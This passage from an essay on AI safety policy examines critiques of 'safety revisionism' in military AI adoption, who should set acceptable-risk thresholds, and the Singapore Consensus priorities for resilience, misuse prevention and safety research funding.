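Another objection is that talk of safety has made it easier for armed forces to adopt unreliable AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and given them looser meanings, so that a system can appear to meet military standards it has never met.

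Safety engineers traditionally start by asking how much risk society will accept. Khlaaf and Myers West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. Engineers could then estimate whether a design stayed below that limit. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should only estimate the risk, and public institutions should decide how much is acceptable.

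No comparable limit exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have set their own limits instead, and justify rapid military adoption by citing a race with China and speculative risks to human existence. They think rapid adoption could harm the United States as well as civilians elsewhere, since adversaries can exploit the weaknesses of systems adopted in haste. They want military AI to meet the established standards for defence systems, which require engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the remaining risk to a defined level.

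One objection to using average human performance as the standard for AI systems is that they fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This objection applies to the argument that a targeting model is acceptable if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. It is a good reason to test for failures that a human would never make, especially since thousands of copies of a model can all make the same mistake. But the comparison with humans still matters. If a model caused half as many wrongful deaths as the people it replaced, that would be a strong argument for using it.

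The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits this account only partly. Anthropic's image as a safety-minded company may have made its models easier for the military to accept. But Anthropic also tried to slow one kind of military adoption by arguing that autonomous weapons were unreliable, and the pressure for speed came from the government. Military leaders who believe they are in a race with China would probably want AI quickly even if no company had ever called it safe.

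The critique is more convincing about who should set the limits. If a developer chooses its own threshold, tests its own model and announces that the model has passed, the public has to trust the developer at each step. Independent testing would reduce the problem, but someone other than the developer would still have to decide how many mistakes to allow.

### Research priorities and funding

Changes to the Singapore Consensus suggest that many safety researchers have accepted part of the critics' argument. The 2025 edition divided research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after deployment. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience as a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents shows that efforts to prevent harm are not enough. Resilience includes preparing for failures and misuse, strengthening the systems that attackers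 target, and responding to incidents.

For open-weight models, some researchers recommend testing what a model could do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm. They also recommend careful filtering of training data, which they call the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove, and better ways to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. They propose further work on tracing harmful models that are already circulating. They say society also has to become more resilient, because nobody can rely on prevention alone once the weights are public.

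Their priorities for preventing hacking include tools that favour defenders and faster patching, especially of critical infrastructure. Their biology priorities include screening orders for synthetic DNA and measuring how much a model helps an attacker. Most of the defensive work on this list would help no matter which model the attacker used.

Bengio and colleagues say that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, and they call for more public and private money for safety research. Many of the contributors do such research and would benefit, though that doesn't make them wrong. For misuse, how the money is divided matters at least as much as the total. A grant to make models follow instructions better and a grant to repair hospital software could both count as safety funding, but only the second clearly makes a criminal's work harder. A funder who cares mainly about misuse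 should find out how much goes to each kind of research before concluding that the field has too much money or too little.

Misuse can sometimes be reduced without more research. Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not help enough without stronger incentives to use them. They consider the science for preventing sexual abuse images of children comparatively mature, and see the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and making safeguards hard to remove. Similarly, maintainers of open-source software haven't had time to fix thousands of reported flaws. Paying more maintainers to fix them may prevent more crime than further research on getting models to refuse harmful requests.

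Filtering dangerous biology out of training data still needs research, which would benefit from cooperation between rivals. Bengio and colleagues propose that developers share their filters, and compare this to the way Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Contributors to the Consensus include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, so the idea has some support in both the US and China. But an attacker could also use a filter to collect dangerous text, and a shortage of such text is one of the main obstacles to restoring what filtering removed. Developers would therefore probably have to share their filters privately, which seems feasible because only a few companies train the largest models.
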